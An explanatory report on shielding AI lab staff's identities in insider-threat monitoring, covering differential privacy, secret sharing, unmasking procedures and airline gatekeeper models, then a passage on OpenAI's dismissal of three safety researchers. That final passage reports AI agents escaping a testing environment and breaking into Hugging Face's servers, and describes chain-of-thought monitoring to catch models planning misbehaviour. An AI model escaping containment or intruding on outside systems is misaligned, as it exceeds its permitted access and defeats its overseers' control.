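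## Reporting only totals and computing on encrypted records

Replacing an employee's name with a code doesn't protect her from an executive who can order someone to look it up. A lab can protect her further by showing people only group totals, or by using software to analyse encrypted records that its operators can't read. No AI lab appears to have published results from either approach. The evidence comes from workplace software, other industries and experiments, and several of the experiments had nothing to do with staff.

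### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

The simplest safeguard is to publish a figure only if it covers enough people. Viva Glint, Microsoft's staff survey software, hides scores for groups with fewer than five responses and written comments for groups with fewer than ten, according to Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports*. Both minimums are defaults, and employers can lower the one for scores to three, according to Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*.

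A minimum of two respondents would not keep scores private, because anyone who knew the average and one person's score could work out the other's. If the average is 3 and one person gave a 5, the other must have given a 1. Microsoft chose a minimum of five for Glint to leave more uncertainty, since Glint shows three different scores for each group and a reader could combine them.

Even a high minimum group size doesn't stop someone from working out one person's count by subtraction. Suppose a lab's dashboard shows how many restricted files any group of five or more people copied last month. Subtracting the total for five people from the total for those five plus a colleague gives the colleague's count.

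| Query | People | Files copied |
|---|---|---|
| The whole evaluations team | 12 | 340 |
| Team members with over a year's service | 11 | 60 |
| Difference: the newest member | 1 | 280 |

Both totals meet the minimum, but together they reveal exactly what one person copied. *Sharing privacy-sensitive access to neuroimaging and genetics data* describes a result by Dinur and Nissim that a reader who makes enough simple queries may be able to reconstruct an entire database.

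Glint partly prevents subtraction by hiding a second group. If only one executive answers a survey, Glint hides the support department's scores as well as the executive's, so nobody can subtract the visible departments from the company total. It makes an exception when the second group has at least 400 responses, presumably because one person barely changes an average that large a group produces. That reasoning wouldn't work for counts of copied files, because one thief can account for most of the total.

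A minimum group size may also apply to only some of what a product shows. Viva Insights, which analyses staff emails, meetings and chats, requires groups of at least five in its charts. But according to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, it can give analysts a separate row of data for each employee, without names. If an administrator allows it, employees can remove data about their behaviour from those rows, but not data about their use of Microsoft's AI assistant.

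### k-anonymity for individual rows

k-anonymity applies a minimum group size to individual rows, usually by blurring the identifying details. Here is an invented record before and after, with k set at 5.

| Detail | Original row | Blurred row |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Orion evaluations | Research |
| Office | Dublin | Europe |
| Start date | March 2024 | 2023–2025 |
| Restricted files copied | 280 | 280 |

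A reader of the blurred row knows only that it belongs to one of at least five people. But if all five copied more than 200 files, the table reveals that about each of them. Khan and colleagues also point out that most rules of this kind suit data that an organisation releases once. If a lab publishes a new table every month, a reader can compare the tables and may find that only one person fits both the May group and the June group.

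k-anonymity also doesn't remove the need for a name, since someone has to find out why a person copied 280 files. Paes (2026), in *Mapping Risks to Policy Mitigations for Enterprise Surveillance*, recommends it for insider monitoring, alongside transparent oversight, but doesn't report a test of whether software could still catch anyone.

### Differential privacy and the yearly budget

Differential privacy defends against subtraction by adding random noise to every published figure. It promises that any result is almost equally likely whatever one person's data contain. The US standards agency NIST gave the formal definition in a 2023 draft of guidelines that Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) finished as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. A noisy procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and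 any set of results S,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, any result is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with one version of a person's data as with another.

Suppose a lab publishes a daily count of how many members of a 40-person team opened a restricted report. One person can change this count by at most 1. *DPOAD* (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which adds noise from a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the largest change one person can cause, divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

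Suppose seven of Lopez's colleagues opened a report and the lab publishes a count of 9.3. If Lopez opened one too, the true count is 8 and the noise was 1.3, and if she didn't, the noise was 2.3. Noise of 1.3 is e^((2.3 − 1.3)/2) ≈ 1.65 times as likely as noise of 2.3. A manager who knew what everyone else had done, and thought there was a 50% chance that Lopez had opened a report, would then be only 62% sure that she had.

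The noise makes the count less useful. On 95% of days, the reported count is within about 6 of the true count, which is poor accuracy when the true count is 7 but good when it is 600. Near and colleagues warn that noise has a bigger impact on small groups.

Repeated releases do more damage because privacy losses add up. At an ε of 0.5 a day, simple addition gives a total of 125 after 250 working days. A result could then be up to about 10⁵⁴ times as likely with Lopez's data as without it, which gives her almost no protection. Tighter methods of adding up the losses, which weaken the guarantee slightly, still give a total of about 69. NIST's draft describes a consensus that an ε of 1 or less protects people well in most cases, though many real systems use values up to 20. If Lopez opens a report every day, the noise in the average of 250 daily counts shrinks to about 0.18, so her contribution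 of 1 stands out to anyone who knows the others' habits.

To keep the year's total privacy loss at 1, the lab would have to add noise of scale 250 to each daily count, which would make the counts useless for a team of 40. Monthly counts covering 3,000 staff would need a scale of only 12. Differential privacy therefore suits occasional reports about large groups.

A lab buying such a system should also ask whether the noise hides all of a person's activity or only single events. If the published figure is the number of files opened, someone who opens 300 files changes it by 300, and hiding all of her activity at ε = 0.5 takes noise of scale 600. Hiding only single events takes noise of scale 2, which would conceal whether she opened one particular file but not that she opened hundreds. The draft treats this choice as more important than ε in many ways.

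Microsoft claims that differential privacy ensures managers' reports in Viva can never identify individuals. That claim is too strong, because differential privacy only limits how much a report reveals, and the limit depends on ε. Adding noise to the reports also doesn't protect the underlying logs from anyone who can open or steal them.

### Why noise can't single out a thief

The noise that hides whether Lopez opened a report would also hide whether she stole one. In *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015) describe finding unusual records and protecting privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks".

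Differential privacy severely limits software that flags individual employees. Suppose the software flags a thief 90% of the time. If its list of flagged employees satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.5, replacing her records with innocent ones can raise her chance of not being flagged by a factor of at most 1.65, from 10% to 16.5%. The software would therefore have to flag at least 83% of honest employees. To flag 80% of thieves and only 0.01% of honest staff, ε would have to be at least ln(0.8 ÷ 0.0001) ≈ 9 for a single run. These limits follow from the definition of differential privacy, so better software can't avoid them.

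Okada and colleagues relax the problem by counting unusual records instead of naming them, which would tell a lab that something odd is happening but not who is doing it. Even the count needs a lot of noise. They treat a record as unusual when fewer than k others are close to it, so removing one person can make several neighbours look unusual. With one measurement per person and k set at 5, one person can change the count by 11.

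Mohammady and colleagues designed a system for organisations that send data to an outside security firm, and it gives less protection to records that look suspicious. The firm estimates what is normal from heavily noised data, and the organisation uses that estimate to concentrate protection on records that are probably harmless. The system improved accuracy over ordinary Laplace noise by 100–500% on credit-card data and 300–600% on network and building data, but sometimes not at all on parking data. None of the tests used staff data. At a lab, an honest engineer with unusual habits would get the least privacy because their records would look suspicious.

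*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to search a network of contacts for suspects while protecting only innocent people's privacy. The search starts from a known suspect. When it needs to find a new cluster of suspects, it adds noise to a measure of how closely each person is linked to the suspects already found, then investigates the people who rank highest. The final list of suspects reveals little about innocent people's contacts. In simulations on two social networks, the method found almost as many targets as a search without noise.

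But the investigator sees everyone's contacts throughout and examines many innocent people. The organisation also decides who counts as innocent, so if a lab treats leaking a hidden safety report as an offence, the method doesn't protect the person who leaked it.

### Useful totals

Totals are good for finding risky systems. They can show that 2,000 people have access to a repository that only 40 use, or that uploads to personal accounts doubled after the lab changed its file-sharing tool. The lab can fix either problem without learning anyone's name.

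Noisy totals can also show whether the lab follows its own rules, such as requiring two approvals for each copy of the model weights. An outside auditor could use them to check whether alerts fall unfairly on safety staff. Suppose a lab of 5,000 people has 100 safety staff, and its software flags 125 people in a year. If the alerts were spread evenly, two or three safety staff would be flagged. If the real number were 20, noise of scale 2 would not hide the excess. *Access Denied* (2025) tested this kind of audit on algorithms outside staff monitoring. Noisy totals gave reliable results at ε = 0.5 with 1,000 people, and at ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000.

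Staff should see totals as well. A lab could tell them every quarter how many alerts it investigated, how many message searches it ran and how many names it revealed. These figures should cover the whole company, because reporting one revealed name in a team of 12 would lead colleagues to guess whose it was.

Security teams have been slow to adopt differential privacy, even for totals. Sedraoui, Benmachiche and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about it in their survey, *Exploring the Integration of Differential Privacy in Cybersecurity Analytics*, but they acknowledge that no method of safely analysing security data has yet been widely adopted. The survey reports no new experiments.

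### Four ways to limit who sees individual records

Catching a thief requires individual records, but a lab can limit who sees them while software does the analysis.

| Method | Who can still see the records | Main cost | Use for catching insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Anyone with an account or program that can decrypt them | Very low | Routine protection for stored logs |
| Secure enclave | The approved program, and anyone who breaks the hardware's protection | Special hardware and careful review of the code | No published use beyond research designs |
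| Computation on split or encrypted records | Anyone who holds the key or enough of the pieces | Slow, and hard to adapt to new questions | Prototypes only; the nearest real use is in finance |
| Detection on the employee's device | Whoever administers the device | Less context, and a risk of tampering | DLP often checks files on laptops, but keeping all records there is experimental |

Whichever method a lab chooses, the file server that first recorded an action may keep a readable copy of the record. If executives can get that copy by asking for it, the method does little to protect staff's privacy.

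Encryption at rest scrambles stored logs, so a thief who takes a disk or a backup can't read them. But software normally has to decrypt data before anyone can use it, as d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba (2023) explain in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*. Every lab should encrypt its logs, but staff have little reason to find this reassuring, because an analyst or executive with the right account can still read all of them.

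A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory. Even the machine's administrator can't read the data or change the program inside, and the hardware produces cryptographic proof of which program is running. A lab could let staff representatives inspect a detection program that outputs only its ten strongest alerts a day, and staff could then use the proof to check that the lab is running exactly that program.

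Enclaves mainly protect customers from the company that hosts their data, which is a weakness here because a lab may own the machine used to monitor its staff. Researchers with physical access to such hardware have repeatedly extracted secrets from it. Goutam and colleagues cite SGX-Log, a 2017 design that uses enclaves to secure system logs, but no company seems to have described using an enclave to detect insider threats.

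Several parties can also analyse records that none of them can read alone. Suppose Lopez copied 280 files. Software splits this number into 613, 904 and 763, which add up to 2,280, or 280 once the thousands are dropped. The security team, a staff representative and an outside auditor each get one piece, which looks random on its own. If the software does this for every employee, each party can add up its own pieces, and the three sums together reveal only the company total. The parties can also learn whether one person exceeded a limit, and nothing else, but this requires more messages between them.

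Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate on encrypted records without decrypting them. Someone still holds the key, although a lab can split it so that several people must agree to decrypt a result. d'Aliberti and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the technique took a lot of time and storage, and they expected it to become at least 100,000 times faster.

The closest real example is in financial crime, where AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, worked with members of a public-private alliance on tools that look for anomalous behaviour in encrypted data, according to *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2026). *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) describes a prototype for internal controls that uses homomorphic encryption to check whether event logs follow a set process. The researchers tested it on one real log and two artificial ones, running both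 sides of the exchange on a single laptop. A lab might use something similar to confirm that two people approved each copy of its weights.

These methods protect the records that go into a calculation, but not the person it singles out. Okada and colleagues point out that earlier work on using them to find outliers ignored the privacy lost when someone sees the result. An alert that names Lopez exposes her just as much even if the software never decrypted her files.

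Detection software can also run on an employee's own laptop and send only alerts to the security team. To improve the software without collecting records, a lab can use federated learning. Each device or office trains a copy of the detector on its own data and sends only the changes to it to a central server, which averages them and returns an improved version. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that these changes can reveal whose data produced them unless the lab adds another protection.

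A detector on one laptop also can't easily tell whether Lopez's colleagues do the same things, the comparison Google's Facade relies on. And a thief has a copy of the detector to practise against.

Federated learning has worked in other areas of security. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) tested it on spam texts and Android malware, and found that uneven data across devices mostly made little difference. But training became slower and less stable when some devices had far more threats than others. Insider detection is an extreme case, because almost no laptop at a lab holds any examples of theft.

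### How much accuracy these protections cost

In *FedAT*, Gayathri, Sajjanhar and colleagues (2024) compared a federated insider detector with one trained on all the records in one place. They divided the data so that each site had records of only some kinds of attack, and each site generated artificial examples to make up for its shortage of real cases.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) tested differential privacy on heart recordings by adding noise during training. The noise limits what the finished model reveals about the people whose data it was trained on. The model can still raise an alert about someone whose records it checks later, because the noise doesn't hide that person.

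| Data | Protection | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT v4.2: 1,000 simulated staff, 70 insiders | Federated learning | F-score | 0.783 | 0.680 |
| CERT v5.2: 2,000 simulated staff, 30 insiders | Federated learning | F-score | 0.779 | 0.739 |
| Heart recordings | Differential privacy in training, ε = 1 | AUROC | 0.741 | about 0.610 |

The F-score combines the share of cases the software catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. AUROC is the chance that the software ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At ε = 1, the heart monitor's AUROC fell more than halfway to 0.5. The noise slowed training by only a few seconds a round, so its main drawback was lower accuracy.

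The results for insiders are harder to trust. Gayathri and colleagues also report federated scores of 0.742 and 0.748 for what look like the same settings, which would make the losses smaller. Without the artificial examples, federated learning scored 0.640 on CERT v4.2, while the supposedly stronger central method scored only 0.289. Keeping records apart shouldn't improve detection that much, so the central version may have been badly tuned. The privacy gain was also modest, because each site still saw its own employees' records. This would protect staff in Dublin from headquarters but not from their local security team.

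Much better scores are possible on easier problems. *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.99 with federated learning and a total ε of 10. It used logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, where failures aren't deliberately disguised. An ε of 10 is also a much weaker privacy guarantee than the usual target of 1.

Both CERT datasets, versions 4.2 and 6.2, are synthetic and come from the Software Engineering Institute. According to *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), they contain simulated activity, scripted incidents and simulated personality scores. Researchers use CERT because they have little choice. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) found no comprehensive real dataset open to the public. Version 6.2 has only five insiders among 4,000 users, so catching one more insider raises the detection rate by 20 percentage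 points.

Kantchelian and colleagues warn that CERT's honest employees behave too predictably, which may make false alerts look rarer than they would be in a large company. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) wrongly calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset".

A lab could get much better evidence by repeating Google's test of Facade, running a protected and an unprotected detector on the same logs, and comparing how many of the volunteer attackers each finds.

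## Deciding when an employee's name is revealed

Whichever detector a lab uses, someone will eventually ask whose account triggered a serious alert. A lab that promises its staff privacy is promising to reveal the employee's name only through a fixed procedure.

No AI lab appears to have published a procedure for deciding when to reveal an employee's name. The most useful precedents come from airlines, which keep pilots' names confidential in recorded flight data, and from German computer scientists who designed software to control when names are revealed.

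### From alert to name in seven steps

A lab could combine those ideas like this:

1. The lab writes down a threshold, listing the kinds of evidence that justify unmasking.
2. An analyst submits a request that sets out the evidence, the innocent explanations she has checked and her reason for needing a name.
3. At least two people outside security and management approve or refuse the request, with reasons.
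4. The software gives the name to one investigator, along with only the records that bear on the case.
5. The software enters the request, the decision and the disclosure in a record that nobody can secretly alter.
6. The lab tells the employee once this can no longer damage the investigation.
7. If the investigation clears her, the lab deletes the link between her name and the case.

An alert alone shouldn't be enough to reveal a name, because nearly all alerts are false. Suppose 1.3% of alerts are true, and uploads to a private account are 50 times as common among flagged thieves as among flagged honest staff. An alert combined with such an upload would then have about a 40% chance of being true. A lab might reasonably reveal someone's name at 40%, but not suspend her. Labs won't know these figures precisely, but they can still decide in advance which combinations of evidence are enough.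 Otherwise managers could write a rule to fit the person they want to find. Uganda Civil Aviation Authority guidance on flight data similarly expects an airline to agree on its identification procedure before the event.

The limit in step 4 matters because a name can be used to find every other record about a person. Flegel, Raabe and Wacker (2009), in *Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung*, argue that an auditor should get readable records only after unmasking, and only those the case requires. A request about uploads in October shouldn't give the auditor access to three years of messages. Looking up an employee's code from her name should need the same approval as unmasking, since it reveals just as much.

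For step 5, each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the lab sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every week, it can't secretly rebuild the chain. The hashes expose edits but not disclosures that were never recorded, so the software should write the entry before it releases the name. The entries should contain case numbers rather than names so that the lab can carry out step 7 without breaking the chain.

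Telling an employee that her name was revealed lets her correct a mistake and makes it harder for the company to misuse the system in secret. It may also frighten someone who did nothing wrong, so the notice should explain the general reason for the alert, who approved the request and how the case ended. Any delay in giving notice needs a time limit, such as 90 days, with a new approval for each extension. Without a limit, a company could avoid telling anyone by never closing an investigation.

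Deleting the alert also carries a risk. If investigators wrongly clear a thief in March, the thief would have a clean record in September. The lab could reduce this risk by keeping the alert under the software's permanent code for the employee, without the name.

### Splitting the key among three people

Secret sharing lets a lab divide a decryption key among several approvers so that none of them can reveal a name alone. The best-known method, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides the key in the equation of a line or curve.

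Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The software picks a random slope, here 5, and hides the key in the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17)

It gives each person one point on the line, then erases the key and the slope.

| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
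| Staff representative | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Outside auditor | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Ombudsperson | 3 | 22 | 5 |

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key.

- The representative and the auditor find a slope of 0 − 12 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 12 − 5 = 7.
- The auditor and the ombudsperson find a slope of 5 − 0 = 5. Going back two steps from x = 2 gives 0 − 10 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17.
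- The representative and the ombudsperson find a change of 5 − 12 = −7 over two steps, which is 10 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 5, and 12 − 5 = 7.

The representative alone knows only that the line has the value 12 at x = 1. A key of 7 would fit a slope of 5, a key of 8 would fit a slope of 4, and each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope. Since every slope was equally likely, her share tells her nothing about the key. (Real systems use enormous numbers, because anyone could simply try all 17 keys.)

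With plain secret sharing, once two holders rebuild the key to unmask an employee in one case, anyone who sees the key can decrypt every other name the lab encrypted with it. Threshold decryption avoids this by never rebuilding the key. Petersen (2018) built a prototype that combines Shamir's method with ElGamal encryption, as part of a project on detecting insider attacks in pseudonymised logs.

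Decrypting a name in ElGamal involves raising a number c, stored with the name, to the power of the key. With threshold decryption, each holder raises c to the power of their own share and sends only the result. In the example, the representative sends c¹² and the auditor sends c⁰. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives c²⁴, which equals c⁷ because the exponents also wrap round at 17. The software can then decrypt the name. With realistic numbers, nobody could work out the key from these results, and decrypting the next name would need two new contributions.

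The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the three holders will act independently. Suppose each would give in to an improper request 10% of the time. If they decide separately, the chance that at least two give in is about 2.8%. If all three answer to the same executive and give in together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one holder.

A two-of-three rule also lets the other two holders overrule the staff representative. A lab could give her a veto by encrypting each name a second time with a key that only she holds, but she would then need a deputy for holidays and illness.

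### Revealing a name after enough suspicious events

Instead of relying on anyone's approval, Biskup and Flegel (2001), in *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, build the threshold into the records themselves. Flegel's later paper with Raabe and Wacker describes how this could work in a company:

1. Security staff define an attack pattern that takes at least n different actions.
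2. The software encrypts a user's identity with a random key and splits the key into shares, so that anyone needs n of them to recover it.
3. Each action in the pattern has its own share. When the user performs that action, the security administrator receives the share.
4. Once the user has completed the pattern, the administrator has enough shares to calculate the key and read the name.

When suspicious behaviour fits no known pattern, people chosen in advance must combine the shares they hold to reveal the employee's name. Flegel and colleagues want to automate unmasking for known patterns because these approvers have limited time. If they had to handle every case, the company would have to set the threshold for unmasking so high that security would suffer.

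This design resists pressure better than approval by people does. Until someone completes a pattern, the administrator doesn't have enough shares to reveal the name, even if an executive pressures them to.

The weakness is that someone has to choose which actions count and how much. A designer can give an action more weight by attaching several shares to it. Suppose a lab reveals a name after five shares and chooses these weights:

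| Action | Shares released by a thief | Shares released by an engineer reporting a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Opens another team's restricted files | 1 | 1 |
| Saves copies outside the project folder | 2 | 2 |
| Sends a copy to an outside address | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

Changing the weights wouldn't separate these two people, because they do the same things. Exempting messages to regulators would separate them, because the engineer would then reach only three shares. Flegel and colleagues give an employee who emails internal documents to an outside address as one example of an attack. Their claim that staff can be sure of confidentiality if they follow the security rules is too strong, since an honest employee might complete a badly designed pattern without breaking any rules.

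The software also has to recognise relevant events as they happen. Slagell and Yurcik point out that the system that creates the pseudonyms must predict, much as a detection system does, when someone may need a real name. This is feasible with fixed rules but much harder with a system such as Google's Facade, which doesn't check for a set list of steps that a thief would take. Most of Facade's cases would still need human approvers.

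A lab could reserve automatic unmasking for a few patterns with almost no innocent explanation, such as disabling a laptop's logging and then copying model weights without approval. For fraud detection, Flegel and colleagues recommend that the data protection officer and the works council, which employees elect, help write the rules. Their paper grew out of an in-house project at the software company SAP, but it doesn't report a trial with staff. They acknowledge that administrators with the highest system rights could bypass the scheme by reading keys from the computer's memory or changing its settings.

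### How airlines protect pilots' names

Airlines record data on routine flights and use software to find flights that went outside set limits, for instance by descending too fast near the ground. The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* requires this monitoring for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg. It also requires programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data.

A fast descent may have a good explanation, such as an instruction from air traffic control, but the analyst reviewing it works with de-identified data. FAA guidance from 2004 defines this as data without anything that could link it to a particular flight, date or crew. *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs*, from ALPA, a North American pilots' union, describes how a designated union pilot called a gatekeeper can phone the crew and ask what happened when the analyst needs an explanation.

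The *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023) from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, sets out the gatekeeper's role. A group of safety, training, flight operations and union representatives meets, ideally every month, to review events. Only the gatekeeper can link the data to a crew, and the gatekeeper should not also hold a management role overseeing pilots. The gatekeeper can question the crew and report back without naming them, and the airline can't punish pilots for declining to talk.

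If the gatekeeper's conversation doesn't settle the matter, the group can order further training, confidentially and not as discipline. As a last resort, it can ask for the crew's names, but the decision must be unanimous, so the union representative has a veto. The gatekeeper tells the crew about the decision, and they may bring union representatives to any interview. Nothing goes on a pilot's personal file, and the airline can't keep identifiable data longer than the legal minimum or, if the law sets no minimum, a period agreed with the union. The airline and the union both audit the programme, and either can end the agreement if the other misuses the data. The group also monitors how often gatekeepers call, because too many calls would make each one less useful.

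Unions therefore negotiate the rules, supply the person who knows the names and help check for abuse. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, which explains how to comply with the British rule, says management and crew representatives should sign the procedure. The procedure must state when the airline may withdraw confidentiality because of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. Where there is no union, the crew can nominate representatives, and an outsider acceptable to both sides can contact pilots. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) introduces revised European guidance from January 2028 and warns that airlines may have to update their agreements.

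The promise not to punish has limits. Flight Safety Foundation (2004) guidance defines "nonpunitive" to mean that neither airlines nor regulators use the data for discipline or sanctions. A US Department of Transportation rule stops the regulator from using data from approved programmes for enforcement "except for criminal or deliberate acts". *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs* (Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2012) explains that the rule doesn't cover discipline by the airline. Pilots depend on their union's agreement for that protection. The regulator also can't stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over data in a civil case.

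### Whether pilots believe the promise

Many pilots distrust management even when they accept that only the gatekeeper can see their names. *Establishing the Reliability and Validity of the Perceptions of Flight Operations Quality* (Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2011) surveyed 199 flight staff at one US airline. Of those who gave an opinion, about 75% agreed that only gatekeepers could see identities. But just 26% trusted management not to misuse the data against individual pilots, and 77% worried about discipline.

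Pfleiderer and Chidester think that pilots may accept the description of the gatekeeper's job but doubt that it works that way. They suggest asking pilots directly whether they fear that managers will pressure the gatekeeper, or identify crews without involving the gatekeeper. A lab should ask its staff both questions, because the remedies differ. More independent approvers would help with the first fear but would not stop managers from identifying staff through a second copy of the logs.

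Lowe and colleagues surveyed 83 pilots at a US government flight operation with extremely strong protections against discipline. Of these pilots, 36% distrusted management and 46% feared discipline. The researchers suggest that some trusted the current gatekeeper but not a possible successor. The lower figures are encouraging, but the two groups of pilots worked for very different employers, so stronger protections may not explain the gap. People could also have answered either survey twice.

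The government programme improved flying without naming anyone. Lowe and colleagues analysed 5,194 flights over 53 months and tested whether pilots exceeded two limits less often after everyone received quarterly reports explaining the problem. The rate fell by a statistically significant amount in seven of 20 tests (one result was borderline) and never rose significantly. The study had no comparison group without the reports and covered only two of about 53 kinds of event. The closest equivalent in a lab is careless file handling, which the lab can often fix by showing whole teams what keeps going wrong.

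The same paper describes what can happen without such protections. Software in American air traffic control alerts managers when aircraft come too close together. It was officially meant to reduce errors, but managers routinely used it for discipline, and controllers and pilots called it the "snitch patch".

None of this measures whether gatekeepers lead pilots to report more dangers. The evidence that distrust reduces reporting is better. In *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, 54% of 270 pilots lacked confidence in their employer's "just culture", its policy of not punishing honest mistakes. This led them to withhold safety information or report it selectively, mainly for fear of reprisals.

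Events outside a reporting system can also undermine it. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Flight safety reporting* recounts that safety reports at a regional airline fell ten-fold almost overnight during consultation on redundancies. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a good procedure for revealing names may not keep reports coming when a lab is planning layoffs.

### Errors in the cockpit and intent in the lab

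Flight data teams look mostly for mistakes, while insider-risk teams look for people who mean to do harm. A pilot who descended too fast usually wants to avoid doing it again, so the gatekeeper can phone and ask why. A thief who got the same call could delete files, invent a story or leave the country. The US protection against enforcement also excludes deliberate acts, which are what an insider-risk team looks for. A lab therefore can't promise not to punish, as aviation does, and it can't always notify an employee as soon as it learns her name.

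But like the pilots, most people an insider-risk system flags have done nothing wrong. For a minor alert, such as an engineer opening files outside her project, a lab could let a gatekeeper ask her for an explanation and report it without her name. For a large upload to a private account, the gatekeeper should first check quietly whether a manager had authorised it. A thief might explain away a minor alert, so repeated alerts should lead to a full request for unmasking.

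A lab also has to decide how far to copy the union's veto. A unanimous rule works for airlines partly because they can often fix a problem with training, without learning the pilot's name. Training won't stop someone stealing model weights, and under a unanimous rule one member could block a justified investigation. For suspected theft, a two-of-three rule with a written appeal to an outsider seems better. For minor breaches of policy, where delay does little harm, the staff representative could have a veto.

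The separation of roles is easier to apply at AI labs. Whether an analyst is looking for mistakes or theft, an employee can be sure the analyst doesn't know her name only if someone else controls access to it. Many labs have no union to appoint a gatekeeper, but staff could elect one, with a fixed term and protection from dismissal by executives who might want names.

### How approval fails

A company can formally follow every step and still reveal employees' names to any powerful person who wants them. Each kind of failure would leave different evidence.

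| Failure | Record that would show it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Routine approval | Time spent on each request, questions asked, refusals and reasons | Approval within minutes, with identical wording |
| Approvers who share a boss | Reporting lines, pay decisions and removals of approvers | One executive can reward or dismiss two of the three |
| Emergency exceptions | Reason, start and end of each emergency, and the later review | Most names come out this way, or reviews never happen |
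| Unmasking to find a critic | What prompted each request, and every search before it | The search began with an embarrassing article and not an alert |

A high approval rate may mean that approvers are careless or that analysts submit only strong cases. An outside auditor can test the approvers by planting fictitious requests with weak evidence. Approvers who catch half of all weak requests would have only a 3% chance of approving five in a row, so approvers who approve all five are probably not reading carefully.

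A lab rarely needs to learn an employee's name in a hurry, though an emergency can become an excuse to skip the usual approval. If someone is copying model weights, software can suspend the account before anyone learns whose it is. A threat of violence might be a real exception, because security staff have to find the person. Even then, the emergency power to reveal a name without approval should expire within a day, and the usual approvers should review every use of it.

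Unmasking employees to find a critic is the hardest failure to detect, because whoever requests it will probably cite a genuine breach. For example, an engineer who copied a hidden test result may well have broken the rules on restricted files. Counting how many unmasked employees had recently raised concerns won't show whether the lab is targeting critics, since gathering evidence for a concern can itself trigger alerts. A fairer comparison includes only people with similar alerts. If the lab unmasked 10% of them overall but 40% of those who had complained about a model, it would need to explain that large difference. Someone outside the company should make this comparison and then destroy the matched list, because it would identify critics.

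With threshold decryption, every approver can also keep a private list of the requests they answered. If an investigation file contains a name but fewer than two lists show a matching request, an auditor knows that someone bypassed the procedure, perhaps by reading the original server logs.

The procedure does not cover investigations that start with a known employee, as when OpenAI's investigators reportedly asked three safety researchers to unlock their phones. A lab should therefore require the same evidence, approval and record before anyone searches a named employee's files or messages.

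## Protecting staff who raise safety concerns

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak inquiry that focused on them by name. The researchers say they were doing their jobs and raising safety concerns, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. This is the most informative public case of what a lab's leak inquiry can do to people who speak up, but the two sides disagree about the most important facts. The case suggests several protections for staff, though no lab appears to have published a test of any of them.

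### From a press report to three dismissals

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a paper, with Jasmine Wang as a co-author, arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this. All three later worked at OpenAI. They say they warned colleagues there about new designs that would make models more capable but harder to understand or control, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

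Two of them also dealt with outsiders. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

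Korbak's outside contacts came from an official investigation. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, investigate the attack, and Korbak says he was METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help interpret the logs. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

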